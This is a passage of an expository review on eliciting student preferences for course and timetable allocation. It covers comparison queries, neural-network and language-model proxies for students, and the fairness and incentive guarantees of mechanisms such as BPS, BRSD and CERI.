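A value query asks a bidder how much a package is worth to her. An order query, also called a comparison query, asks which of two packages she prefers. A demand query gives a price for each item and asks which package she would buy. A-CEEI's price search also uses demand queries, but the computer answers them from each student's report.

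A bidder may know which of two packages she prefers without knowing what either is worth, so order queries can be easier to answer than value queries. But Hudson and Sandholm, in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, point out that order queries can't show which of two bidders values a package more. An auctioneer who wants to maximise total value must therefore ask other questions as well. BPS needs only each student's own ranking, so it avoids this problem.

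Hudson and Sandholm simulated auctions with two bidders and ten items, where asking for every value would take 2,046 questions. Their program assumed that adding an item never makes a package worse, so each answer also limited what other packages could be worth. When it picked questions at random, it still asked nearly all of them. When it skipped packages that could no longer be part of the best division, it needed only 17 per cent, or about 175 questions per bidder. An earlier rule, which asked about the package that appeared in the most remaining divisions, needed about half or all of the questions, depending on how it broke ties.

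### When are a few questions enough?

Blum and colleagues studied how many questions an auctioneer must ask to divide items between two bidders. The number is small if the first bidder values each item independently of the others. With thirty items, the auctioneer asks her for thirty values, then shows them to the second bidder as prices and asks what he would buy. He takes a package only if it is worth more to him than to her, so 31 questions are enough to find the best division, however complicated his preferences are.

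Small packages also make the best division easier to find. Suppose two bidders each want one of many possible packages of three items. If the auctioneer divides the items at random, there is a 1 in 64 chance that all six items in the best pair of packages go to the right people. After asking the bidders about 300 random divisions, he has a 99 per cent chance of having found the best one. This wouldn't work for a whole university, because even with ten people who want three items each, the chance that a random division is right is 1 in 10^30.

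Other preferences are hard to discover by asking questions, even though they can be described in a few words. In an example by Blum and colleagues, 100 items form a ten-by-ten grid. Ann is happy with any complete row and Ben with any complete column. They can't both be happy, because every row shares an item with every column. Now suppose we toss a coin for each item, and Ann would also be happy with exactly the items that came up heads and Ben with exactly those that came up tails. Dividing the items this way makes them both happy.

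An auctioneer who knows everything except the coin tosses can learn something from Ann only by asking about a package that leaves out at least one item in each row. She says yes only if all the missing items came up tails, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 1,024. He therefore needs at least 510 value queries on average, although Ann and Ben could each have listed their eleven packages in a few minutes. With a grid of thirty rows and columns, he would need more than 500 million. Fewer demand queries are needed, but their number still grows exponentially with the number of rows.

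An auctioneer can also find the best division without fully learning the bidders' preferences. Suppose two bidders are each happy with any package of at least a certain size, except for one package of exactly that size. With thirty items, Blum and colleagues' method finds the best division in about nine questions, whereas identifying a bidder's exception could take more than 145 million.

A university likewise needs to know only enough to choose each student's package, and it can ask fewer questions if it first lets students volunteer what they already know.

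### Adding comparisons to Course Match

*Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* proposes Machine Learning-powered Course Match (MLCM), a version of Course Match in which students fill in the usual form and can then answer questions about which of two schedules they prefer.

After a student submits her course values and pair adjustments, a program uses them to calculate the values of many schedules and trains a separate neural network for her on the results. The network is built so that an empty schedule is worth nothing and an extra course never makes a schedule worse, since students can drop courses before classes begin. Otherwise it can represent any preferences, including effects among three or more courses. In Munich, these constraints wouldn't help to rank complete timetables, because each timetable contains one group per class and so none contains another.

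MLCM also treats blanks on the form differently from Course Match. Because the student may have forgotten a course she left blank, MLCM initially gives it half the lowest value she entered for any course. In one of the paper's examples, a student leaves out two courses, one worth 40 to her and one worth nothing. MLCM starts both at 38. After four answers, it values the first at 45 and the second at 32, so if her favourites filled up, it could still give her the worthless course, which she would then have to drop.

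The program next calculates provisional prices so that it can ask about schedules the student can probably afford. It takes the affordable schedule with the highest predicted value and asks her to compare it with another. As she answers, it builds an ordered list. To place a new schedule, it asks her to compare it with the one in the middle of the list, which rules out half the possible positions, and then repeats this with the remaining half. Ten answers are enough to order at least five schedules, and 25 are enough to order at least ten, which shows which schedule she prefers in each of 45 pairs.

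To learn from these answers, the program converts predicted values into probabilities. If M(x) is the network's value for schedule x, the predicted probability that the student prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(M(x) − M(y)))

Two schedules with equal values each have a 50 per cent chance of being the student's choice. If one schedule's value is higher by 2 on the network's internal scale, its chance is 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the student's actual answers more probable.

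The program first trains the network on the form, with a strong penalty for complexity so that the network doesn't copy every mistake. It then continues training on the answers to the comparison questions, with a much weaker penalty so that they can override the form. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* justifies this order by citing evidence that people find it easier to compare options than to assign numbers to them.

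The paper's main example uses a sum of course values instead of a neural network. A student wants two of four courses and can afford any pair except A and B.

| Stage | A | B | C | D | Best affordable pair | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | A and C | 135 |
| Values on the form | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | B and D | 110 |
| After one answer | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | A and D | 125 |
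| After two answers | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | A and C | 135 |

The program first asks her to compare B and D with A and D, the two affordable pairs it scores highest. She prefers A and D, so it raises the value of A and lowers that of B. She then prefers A and C to A and D, so it corrects the order of C and D. The values are still wrong, but they now rank all the affordable pairs correctly.

When students have finished answering questions, the program runs the assignment again with the updated networks. A student can answer as many questions as she likes. If she answers none, the mechanism uses her form as before.

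### What ten answers gained in simulation

Simulated students answered these questions, in classes of 100 where each student wanted five of 25 courses. Some courses were popular, and each student had groups of courses whose combined value was higher or lower than the sum of their separate values.

The researchers then added mistakes to the simulated forms. In the main setting, the simulated students left out about half their courses, starting with those they valued least, and about half their pair adjustments. The values they entered contained random errors with a standard deviation of 23 points. The researchers chose these settings to resemble the students in Budish and Kessler's laboratory, whose reports agreed with 84 per cent of their choices between schedules. The simulated reports agreed with 81 per cent.

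The table shows results from 500 simulated assignments with 25 per cent more seats than students needed. A score of 100 is the average value of a student's schedule when the mechanism uses everyone's true preferences. The last column shows the average score of the worst-off student in each class.

| Information used | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Complete true preferences | 100.0 | 73.1 |
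| Form without mistakes | 98.8 | 72.7 |
| Form with mistakes | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| Form and 1 answer | 80.1 | 42.6 |
| Form and 5 answers | 85.2 | 49.0 |
| Form and 10 answers | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| Form and 20 answers | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Form and 10 answers about random pairs | 79.9 | 42.2 |

Ten well-chosen answers raised the average score by 10.5 per cent and the worst-off student's score by 25.8 per cent. They recovered a little over two-fifths of the average value lost through mistakes on the form. Across all the settings tested, ten answers raised the average score by 7 to 11 per cent and the worst-off student's by 17 to 29 per cent.

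Random questions helped very little because, after five of them, the network could predict the answers more than 90 per cent of the time. It correctly predicted only 50 to 60 per cent of the answers to MLCM's own questions, so it had more to learn from them.

Better information also mattered more than the choice of mechanism. With the same faulty forms, BRSD averaged 76.5, 2.8 points below Course Match, while ten answers added 8.3 points. BPS and BRSD were similarly close in Munich.

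A student could benefit from answering questions even if nobody else did. In that case, 78.5 per cent of simulated students preferred the schedule they got after ten answers. The 10.4 per cent who preferred the schedule based on their form alone lost about 9 per cent of their schedule's value on average.

The simulation may exaggerate these gains. It treats every contradiction between students' forms and their choices in Budish and Kessler's laboratory as a mistake on the form, although some were probably mistakes in the choices. The simulated students therefore probably made too many mistakes on the form, and they made none when comparing schedules. MLCM still did better than Course Match when the researchers halved the settings for form mistakes. In a separate test, the simulated students answered 16 per cent of comparisons wrongly, and the average gain fell from 10.5 to 6.2 per cent.

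Real students may make even more mistakes on these questions, since they often have to compare two schedules that are both near the top of the list. But mistakes also matter less when the two schedules are almost equally good.

The researchers assumed that students who left a course blank had forgotten it, and they built that assumption into their program. If students left courses blank because they didn't want them, MLCM would begin by adding errors to a correct form.

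The form without mistakes scored 98.8, so pair adjustments could express nearly everything the simulated students wanted. The experiments therefore test how well comparisons correct mistakes, but hardly test whether a neural network helps students whose preferences don't fit the form. Such preferences matter more in Munich, where the value of a gap depends on whether a third class fills it.

For Munich, learning the points in the existing formula might work better. If a student chose a two-day timetable over a crowded single day, the program could lower the 30 points for a free day for her. That one answer would change the scores of thousands of packages. A network that is given only the tutor groups in each package would have to learn the same pattern from many separate combinations. But the program still couldn't learn about anything the formula leaves out, such as a favourite tutor.

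### Asking about what the model doesn't know

Each question in MLCM is about the schedule with the highest predicted value among those not yet placed. If the network's prediction for a schedule is too low, the student may never see that schedule. Suppose the network predicts a value of 80 for schedule A and 75 for schedule B. Given the student's earlier answers, A must be worth between 78 and 82, but B could be worth anything from 60 to 90. Another question about A can't change much, while a question about B might reveal that B is better.

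Bayesian optimisation methods use this kind of uncertainty to choose the next question. One common rule is to ask about the option with the highest plausible value, which here is B. If B turns out to be worth 90, it is better than A, but if it is worth only 60, the program can stop considering it.

Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues applied this rule to auctions in *Bayesian Optimization-Based Combinatorial Assignment* (2022). For each bidder, they trained one network to predict the value of a package and another to estimate how high the value could plausibly be. For every package, the program can calculate the highest value that fits the bidder's answers so far. For example, if a bidder values items a, b and c together at 50, then a and b together can't be worth more than 50, because adding c never makes a package worse.

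The second network's estimate lies between the predicted value and this maximum, and is closer to the prediction for packages similar to ones the bidder has already valued. The maximum itself often jumps as soon as a package contains one item more than a package the program has already asked about. If the program used it directly, it would keep adding single items to those packages and leave the remaining items for other bidders.

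Weissteiner and colleagues tested the method in three kinds of simulated spectrum auction, with up to 100 value queries per bidder. In one kind, the result fell 0.06 per cent short of the best possible value, compared with 0.23 per cent for a similar earlier method that ignored uncertainty. The shortfall was also smaller in the other two, but those differences could have been due to chance. The earlier method had already come within about 8 per cent of the best possible value in all three, which left little room for improvement.

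Bidders in these auctions reported values in money, and 40 of the 100 queries were chosen at random to start the program. A student who answers ten comparisons gives the program much less information. The MLCM paper suggests adding a measure of uncertainty but doesn't test one with students' answers.

### A language model that answers for the student

A student may find it easier to describe what she wants than to answer twenty questions. She could write that she wants her classes close together to get an extra day off, likes morning laboratory sessions, and needs one of two similar courses but not both. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving this description to a large language model, which then answers comparison queries on her behalf.

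The student still fills in the Course Match form, and the program trains ten networks on it. The networks start from different random settings, so their predictions differ most for schedules the form gives little information about. The program uses these differences to choose pairs of schedules with a method called double Thompson sampling. It picks a network at random and takes the schedule that network scores highest, then repeats this until it has two different schedules to compare.

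The language model receives the student's text and the two schedules. Following a template, it lists the courses in each schedule, notes which ones she likes, and looks for courses that are better or worse together before choosing a schedule. After about 300 such answers, the program assigns her the schedule that its updated networks score highest.

The language model sometimes contradicts the student's preferences, and its answers may not fit together. The program therefore limits how strongly any one answer can affect the networks. Standard training uses a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the answer it received. This penalty has no upper limit, so one wrong answer that the network considered very unlikely can distort it badly. Soumalias and colleagues use generalised cross-entropy instead, which has the penalty

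(1 − p^q) / q

for some q between 0 and 1. With q = 0.7, for example, an answer that the network gave a 1 per cent chance has 2.5 times the penalty of one it gave a 50 per cent chance. Under the standard penalty, the ratio is 6.6.

They also argue that, as long as the language model is right more than half the time, the student's true preferences minimise the training penalty. Their proof requires the penalties for the two possible answers to add up to a constant, which is true for this formula only when q = 1. It also assumes that every answer is equally likely to be wrong. But if the model misreads what a student wrote about one course, it may give a wrong answer every time that course comes up.

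### How well did the language model do?

Language models played both roles in the main tests. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, turned each simulated student's numerical preferences from the MLCM experiments into three paragraphs of text without numbers. It then read each text and answered the comparisons. Every course had unlimited seats, so each student could receive any five courses.

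The language model's answers raised the value of the average student's schedule by 19.3 per cent compared with using the form alone. In the same simulation, twenty correct answers from the students raised it by 14.2 per cent. The margin of error for the first figure was 6.5 percentage points, so the difference between the two could be due to chance. About a quarter of students ended up with a worse schedule than they would have had with the form alone.

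Soumalias and colleagues summarise the gain as up to 20 per cent, although it was slightly higher when ChatGPT answered the questions.

| Writer of the text | Answers the questions | Correct answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 72% | 19.3% |
| Llama | ChatGPT | 74% | 21.7% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 72% | 20.7% |

Other parts of the method mattered more than which of these two models was used. Without the step-by-step template, Llama answered only 60 per cent of questions correctly, and the gain was 3.3 per cent, which could have been due to chance. The gain was 8.3 per cent with the standard training penalty, and 10 to 11 per cent with other ways of choosing questions, including random choice.

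Soumalias and colleagues also replaced the language model with simulated answers that were wrong at random. When 70 per cent of these answers were correct, the gain was 26.5 per cent. At 65 per cent it was 18 per cent, at 60 per cent it was 4 per cent, and at 55 per cent students' schedules were 14 per cent worse than before. Llama was right slightly more than 70 per cent of the time but achieved a smaller gain than the simulated answers did at 70 per cent, probably because it repeated the same mistakes, which don't cancel out.

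The texts were probably much better than real students would write. The simulated student made mistakes on her form, but the language model wrote her text from her true preferences. Soumalias and colleagues gave the model a list of her courses in order of value and told it to mention every group of courses that went well or badly together. A real student who forgets a course on the form may also forget it in her text. The researchers report that shorter texts worked too, but those also came from complete and correct information.

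An apparent editing mistake in the printed prompt may have made the task harder. The prompt describes complementary courses as both benefiting and harming a student who takes them together.

The sample student in the paper has no preferences about days or hours, so it isn't clear how well the method would handle the request for an extra day off. The language model would need each course's meeting times, and the networks would have to infer the pattern from its answers. For timetables, a university might do better to have a language model translate such texts into settings for a formula like Munich's and let the student check those settings.

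Newer language models would probably answer more accurately. In a small trial, OpenAI's o1 got more than 80 per cent of comparisons right, but the researchers stopped the trial because it was too expensive. For each student's 300 questions, the model read about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote nearly as many. All three models are now old, so their accuracy is weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 could do.

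No published study appears to have repeated the course experiment with those models. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tests how the format of an auction or matching procedure changes the decisions of language-model agents, and *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) gives such agents ready-made preference lists. The researchers supply the preferences in both studies, so neither tests whether a language model can infer what a person wants from a short text.

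### Language models in auctions

*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar idea in auctions and compares it with an older method. In the older method, a program offers a bidder a package at certain prices and asks whether she would prefer another (a demand query). If she would, the program asks for the value of the package she names (a value query), then removes one item at a time and asks for the value again to find out which items she needs. For a bidder who wants ten packages from thirty items, this can take ten demand queries and 300 value queries.

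In the new version, a language model first asks the bidder an open question about her preferences. It then uses her answer to estimate the values of packages it hasn't asked about, and multiplies each estimate by 0.75 to avoid bidding more than she would pay. The best version came close to the most valuable allocation with a fifth as many queries as the older method.

Language models also simulated the bidders in this experiment, each working from a short description of a person, such as Carlos, who has $7 to spend at a farmer's market and likes only red fruit. Different language models gave similar values to the same packages when they read the same description. That makes the simulation more consistent, but it doesn't show that a real person fitting the description would give similar values. An open question can also take longer to answer than a request for one price, so asking only a fifth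 as many questions may not reduce the bidder's effort by the same proportion.

### Finding and correcting a mistake

A student who disagrees with her ranking can change a setting if she is in Munich, or a course value if she is at Wharton, but a neural network has no such number for her to change. MLCM could still show her its ten highest-rated schedules, but if she disagreed with their order, she could only answer more comparisons or return to her original form. More comparisons might fix one mistake but also change the order of schedules she was happy with.

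*Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* also tests a version that converts each network back into course values and pair adjustments. After ten answers, this version did as well as the main one for the average student and almost as well for the worst-off student. Calculating the assignment took 80 minutes instead of seven, still fast enough for a university. Students could in principle read and edit the converted values and adjustments, but there would be more of them than the students had entered.

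The researchers decided against asking students to approve suggested corrections to their forms, because a student might have to review tens of courses and could make new mistakes. Instead, they suggest telling the student what the program has concluded from her answers, for example that she seems to like a course less than she reported. They haven't tested whether such messages help students notice wrong conclusions.

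Munich already collects the changes students make to their lists by hand, which a learning program could use as comparisons between packages. The program could apply what it learns from a student's changes to packages further down her list, then highlight any that move into her top 30 so that she can check them without rereading the whole page.

A written description is easier to read than a list of numbers, and a student can correct it in her own words. But she can't tell from the text alone how the language model will interpret it. The model gives a reason for each choice, though *Engineering Simplicity* notes that these reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer. She could check a sample of ten choices, but at 72 per cent accuracy she would find about three mistakes, and correcting them would leave about 80 others among the 300 answers.

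## Do fairness and honesty guarantees survive a generated ranking?

A student's ranking is the only information the mechanism has about what she wants, whether a formula, a form or a neural network produced it. Nguyen and colleagues prove that BPS is envy-free, but this means only that no student would prefer another's chances according to the ranking she submitted. Bichler and colleagues add that BPS's guarantees depend on students having a strict ranking of all their packages.

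*Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi, 2025) compares the guarantees of several mechanisms. In the paper, a set of lotteries is ordinally efficient if no other set would be at least as good for every student and better for someone, as judged by stochastic dominance.

| Mechanism | Chances are ordinally efficient | Chances are envy-free | Removing one item ends any envy after the draw | Honest report is best |
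|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRSD | No | No | No | Always |
| A-CEEI | No | No | Yes | In large markets |
| BPS | Yes | Yes | No | In large markets |
| CERI | Yes | Yes | Yes | In large markets |

The last row is their own proposal, competitive equilibrium from random incomes (CERI). It gives each student a random budget and uses the same prices for every possible draw of budgets. Like BPS, it may overfill an item by up to the maximum package size minus one. It combines the fairness guarantees of BPS and A-CEEI, but it also starts from submitted rankings, so it can't correct for an inaccurate one.

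### Envy and waste behind a wrong list

Suppose Mia and Jonas can choose from only two timetables, each with room for one person. One has all its classes on Friday and the other spreads them over three days. Both students live next to the campus and want the spread timetable, but Munich's formula ranks the Friday timetable first for both. Jonas notices and moves the spread timetable to the top of his list, while Mia accepts her list without reading it.

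BPS gives Mia the Friday timetable and Jonas the spread one. According to the submitted lists, both got their first choice and nobody envies anyone. In fact, Mia would rather have Jonas's timetable, and she would have had a one-half chance of getting it if she had corrected her list too.

Now suppose Jonas commutes and really prefers Friday, so only Mia's list is wrong. Both lists put Friday first, so BPS gives each student a one-half chance of each timetable. Neither can envy the other, because their chances are the same. But both would be better off if Jonas got the Friday timetable for certain and Mia got the spread one. The mistake on Mia's list halves Jonas's chance of getting his favourite.

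Envy-freeness holds for each student whose own list is right, however many mistakes the other lists contain, because the proof uses only her ranking and the fact that everyone eats at the same speed. Efficiency, however, depends on everyone's list. Students who enter the same settings get the same list and the same chances, so a bad formula can't cause envy among them, but it can stop them from getting timetables they would prefer.

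The theorem guarantees a finding of no envy under BPS in Munich regardless of what students really wanted, so that finding isn't evidence that no student there preferred another's chances.

### Which mistakes matter?

BPS never uses the part of a student's list below the last package she eats. If she is still eating her fourth package at time 1, the program could reverse the order of everything from the fifth package down without changing the result for her or anyone else.

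Some mistakes near the top do limited harm. Suppose the formula finds a student's ten favourite packages but puts them in the wrong order. BPS still gives her at least as good a chance as anyone else of getting one of those ten, because it guarantees this for any number of packages counted from the top of her list. But another student may have a better chance than she does of getting her true favourite.

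A wrong order among packages she dislikes is therefore usually harmless, but if her favourite is far down the list, she may lose all chance of it.

How far down a ranking needs to be accurate depends on demand. The Wharton student who valued negotiations far above everything else needs the rest of her ranking to be right if she can't get that course. For students who get no package, any acceptable packages missing from the list matter more than its order.

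### When no report is the honest one

BRSD is strategy-proof if students can submit any ranking. If the university allows only some rankings, students whose true ranking is allowed still can't do better than to submit it, since the restriction removes only false reports from their options, but other students can't report truthfully.

Suppose a student needs one group in linear algebra and one in algorithms. Each course has a Monday group and a Thursday group with one seat left. She ranks her four packages like this:

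1. Both on Monday
2. Both on Thursday
3. Linear algebra on Monday, algorithms on Thursday
4. Linear algebra on Thursday, algorithms on Monday

The university asks only for a value for each group, and no set of values can rank both same-day packages above the others. She can give each Monday group 60 points and each Thursday group 40 (the Monday report), or the reverse (the Thursday report). One student chooses before her. He needs only an algorithms group, and she doesn't know which day he prefers.

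| He takes | She gets with her full ranking | With the Monday report | With the Thursday report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms on Monday | Both on Thursday | Two different days | Both on Thursday |
| Algorithms on Thursday | Both on Monday | Both on Monday | Two different days |

If she could report her full ranking, she would get both classes on the same day whatever he did, but with course values she has to guess which group he will take. If there is a 70 per cent chance that he takes the Monday group, the Thursday report gives her a 70 per cent chance of a same-day timetable and the Monday report only 30 per cent.

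Telling her to report truthfully doesn't help, because how much she wants a Monday group depends on the day of her other class. Choosing the report with the fewest mistakes doesn't help either. Every report puts at least two of the six pairs of packages in the wrong order, and the Monday report can get only two wrong, but so can a report that puts her third choice first.

Pair adjustments would solve this student's problem, but other students have preferences that pair adjustments can't express. Munich's settings can also force students to guess. The student who would rather come in on two other days than on Friday alone must either rank Friday too high or leave it blank. Leaving it blank is better only if enough of the other timetables stay available.

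Merting lists three difficulties for participants: working out their preferences over many packages, communicating them, and deciding whether to report them honestly. A short language makes communication easier, but students whose preferences don't fit it may have to think about what everyone else will do.

Choosing from what is left avoids this problem. If the student in the example sees that the Monday algorithms group is full, she takes both Thursday groups. Bichler and colleagues describe FCFS as obviously strategy-proof, meaning that the worst possible result of an honest choice is at least as good as the best possible result of any other choice.

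### When does a simpler language preserve good outcomes?

The economist Paul Milgrom has studied a similar question, mainly for auctions. His results concern Nash equilibria, in which no participant can gain by changing only her own report. *The Promise and Problems of (Auction) Market Design* (Milgrom, 2009) explains that restricting the reports can remove an equilibrium by ruling out reports it requires. It can also create a new one by ruling out the reports that would have improved participants' results.

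In *Simplified mechanisms with an application to sponsored-search auctions*, Milgrom (2010) calls a restriction on reports tight if it creates no new equilibria. He shows that a condition called outcome closure is enough to ensure this. Outcome closure holds if, when everyone else uses only restricted reports, a participant can use a restricted report to get, or come as close as she likes to, any result she could get with an unrestricted one.

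Perez-Richet's *A Note on the Tight Simplification of Mechanisms* proves that the condition is also necessary if participants may have any continuous preferences over results. Suppose the restriction prevents a participant from reaching or approaching a certain result. Suppose also that she values only that result and others very close to it, while everyone else is indifferent. Under the restriction, nobody can gain by changing a report, so the participants are in equilibrium. Without it, she would switch to the report that gets her the result she wants.

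Milgrom considers a package auction in which winners pay their bids. If the auctioneer allows only separate bids for each item, the restriction is tight, even for bidders who want items together. Suppose the highest rival bids for two items are 3 and 4. A bidder who would win both with a package bid of 8 can bid 3.5 and 4.5 instead and get the same items at the same price. She can do this safely only if she knows the other bids.

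Course values also satisfy outcome closure when students choose in a fixed order. Whatever the first student takes, the second can get any remaining package by giving its groups high values. But she has to know or correctly guess what he takes.

Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2011), in *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design*, show that a tight restriction can remove good equilibria, and can even remove every ex-post equilibrium. In an ex-post equilibrium, each person's report remains best whatever preferences the others have. The timetable example has no ex-post equilibrium either, because no set of course values is best for the second student in both cases.

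A random order can also break outcome closure itself. Suppose a coin toss now decides which of two students chooses first, and one of them always wants the Monday algorithms group. The other wants a same-day timetable, so with her full ranking she gets both Monday groups when she chooses first and both Thursday groups when she chooses second. No course values can produce this result, because Monday linear algebra would have to be worth more than Thursday linear algebra in the first case and less in the second.

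Suppose she values two Monday groups at 10, two Thursday groups at 9 and a split timetable at 2. Submitting her full ranking gives her 9.5 on average, the Thursday report 9 and the Monday report 6. If she can report only course values, her best choice is the Thursday report, and the two students are then in an equilibrium that wouldn't exist if she could submit her full ranking.

Restricting what participants can report can also improve results. Search engines sell several advertising positions on a page, and each winner pays a price set by a losing bid. If advertisers can bid separately for each position, there is an equilibrium in which each bids only for the position it wins, so there are no losing bids and the search engine earns nothing. According to Dütting and colleagues, this becomes the only equilibrium if each bid costs a little to make. Requiring each advertiser to make a single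 bid that counts for every position removes this equilibrium.

Milgrom adds that simpler reports can improve results substantially when long reports are burdensome and the mechanism treats missing values as zero. Munich's generated ranking helps in a similar way, by supplying fallbacks that a student might not have written down. But Milgrom's theorem doesn't show that those fallbacks are in the right order. Dütting and colleagues also stress that the benefits he describes depend on participants knowing each other's preferences. They find that if everyone in a package auction has this knowledge, the number of bids needed for an efficient equilibrium grows only with the square of the number of bidders. Without it, bidders may need to bid on every package.

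### Why did students leave out hours?

A student may leave Tuesday morning blank because she can't come, because she wants to influence the result, or because she doesn't want to check a longer list. BPS receives the same list in each case. The guarantees apply if she can't come, since her list is then accurate, but they may not hold for her true preferences if she could have come.

Under BPS, a student doesn't benefit from leaving out hours if this removes only packages from the bottom of her true ranking. The procedure runs the same way until she would have started on the missing packages, and from then on she gets nothing instead. But leaving out hours can help her if the formula ranks those packages too high, as it may for the student who wants to avoid Friday. She might call this strategic even though she is trying to make her list more accurate.

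In the Munich survey, 10 per cent of respondents said they had "strategically" hidden some of their favourite times. This is the survey's best measure of strategic behaviour because students are unlikely to have hidden favourite times to save effort or because they couldn't attend, although some may have misunderstood the question.

The 28 per cent who said they had hidden their least favourite times could have had any of these reasons. But 86 per cent of respondents also said they had reported their preferences truthfully, so at least 14 per cent agreed with both statements. At least half of the students who hid times therefore didn't consider it untruthful. They may have wanted a shorter list, but some may have thought that leaving something out for tactical reasons isn't lying. The survey had no question about whether students would have accepted the times they hid.

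### What if a student likes two packages equally?

The guarantees for BPS also require that students are never indifferent between packages. Katta and Sethuraman (2004), in *A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain*, prove that if people can be indifferent, no mechanism can always be envy-free, ordinally efficient and weakly strategy-proof at the same time. Their proof uses three people who each need one of three items, which could be tutor groups on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday with one seat each.

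Clara likes Monday and Tuesday equally and Wednesday less. David prefers Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday. Emma prefers Monday, then Wednesday, then Tuesday. Only one set of chances is both envy-free and ordinally efficient:

| Student | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| David | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Emma | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Clara can't have any chance of Monday, because she could swap it for a chance of Tuesday with someone who prefers Monday. Similarly, Emma can't have any chance of Tuesday. David and Emma both like Monday best, so they must have equal chances of it, which leaves Emma with a one-half chance of Wednesday. Clara and David both like Wednesday least, so to avoid envy they must share the remaining half of Wednesday equally.

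Clara can gain by claiming to prefer Monday to Tuesday. All three must then get Monday with probability 1/3. Emma gets Wednesday with probability 2/3, and Clara and David each get it with probability 1/6. Clara's chance of getting a group she likes rises from 3/4 to 5/6.

Bichler and colleagues suggest that generating a strict ranking is one way to deal with this problem. It does give BPS the input it needs. But if Clara really is indifferent, the program has to put either Monday or Tuesday first, and one of the guarantees fails in each case:

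- **Tuesday first:** BPS gives the chances in the table. They are efficient, but Clara could do better by moving Monday to the top of her list.
- **Monday first:** Clara has a 5/6 chance of a group she likes and can't improve on it. But the chances aren't efficient, because she could swap her one-third chance of Monday for some of David's chance of Tuesday. He would gain and she would lose nothing.

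Envy-freeness still holds in both cases. As long as the program reorders only packages a student likes equally, every package she truly prefers stays above those she likes less.

How the program orders tied packages can also affect other students. If it always lists Monday before Tuesday, students who don't mind which day they get will compete for Monday seats with students who need them. A separate random order for each student would spread the flexible students across both days, although Bichler and colleagues note that random tie-breaking can't guarantee efficiency either.

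Katta and Sethuraman also provide an algorithm that accepts ties when each person needs one item. It is envy-free and ordinally efficient but not weakly strategy-proof. However, it is fully strategy-proof if people only divide the items into acceptable and unacceptable.
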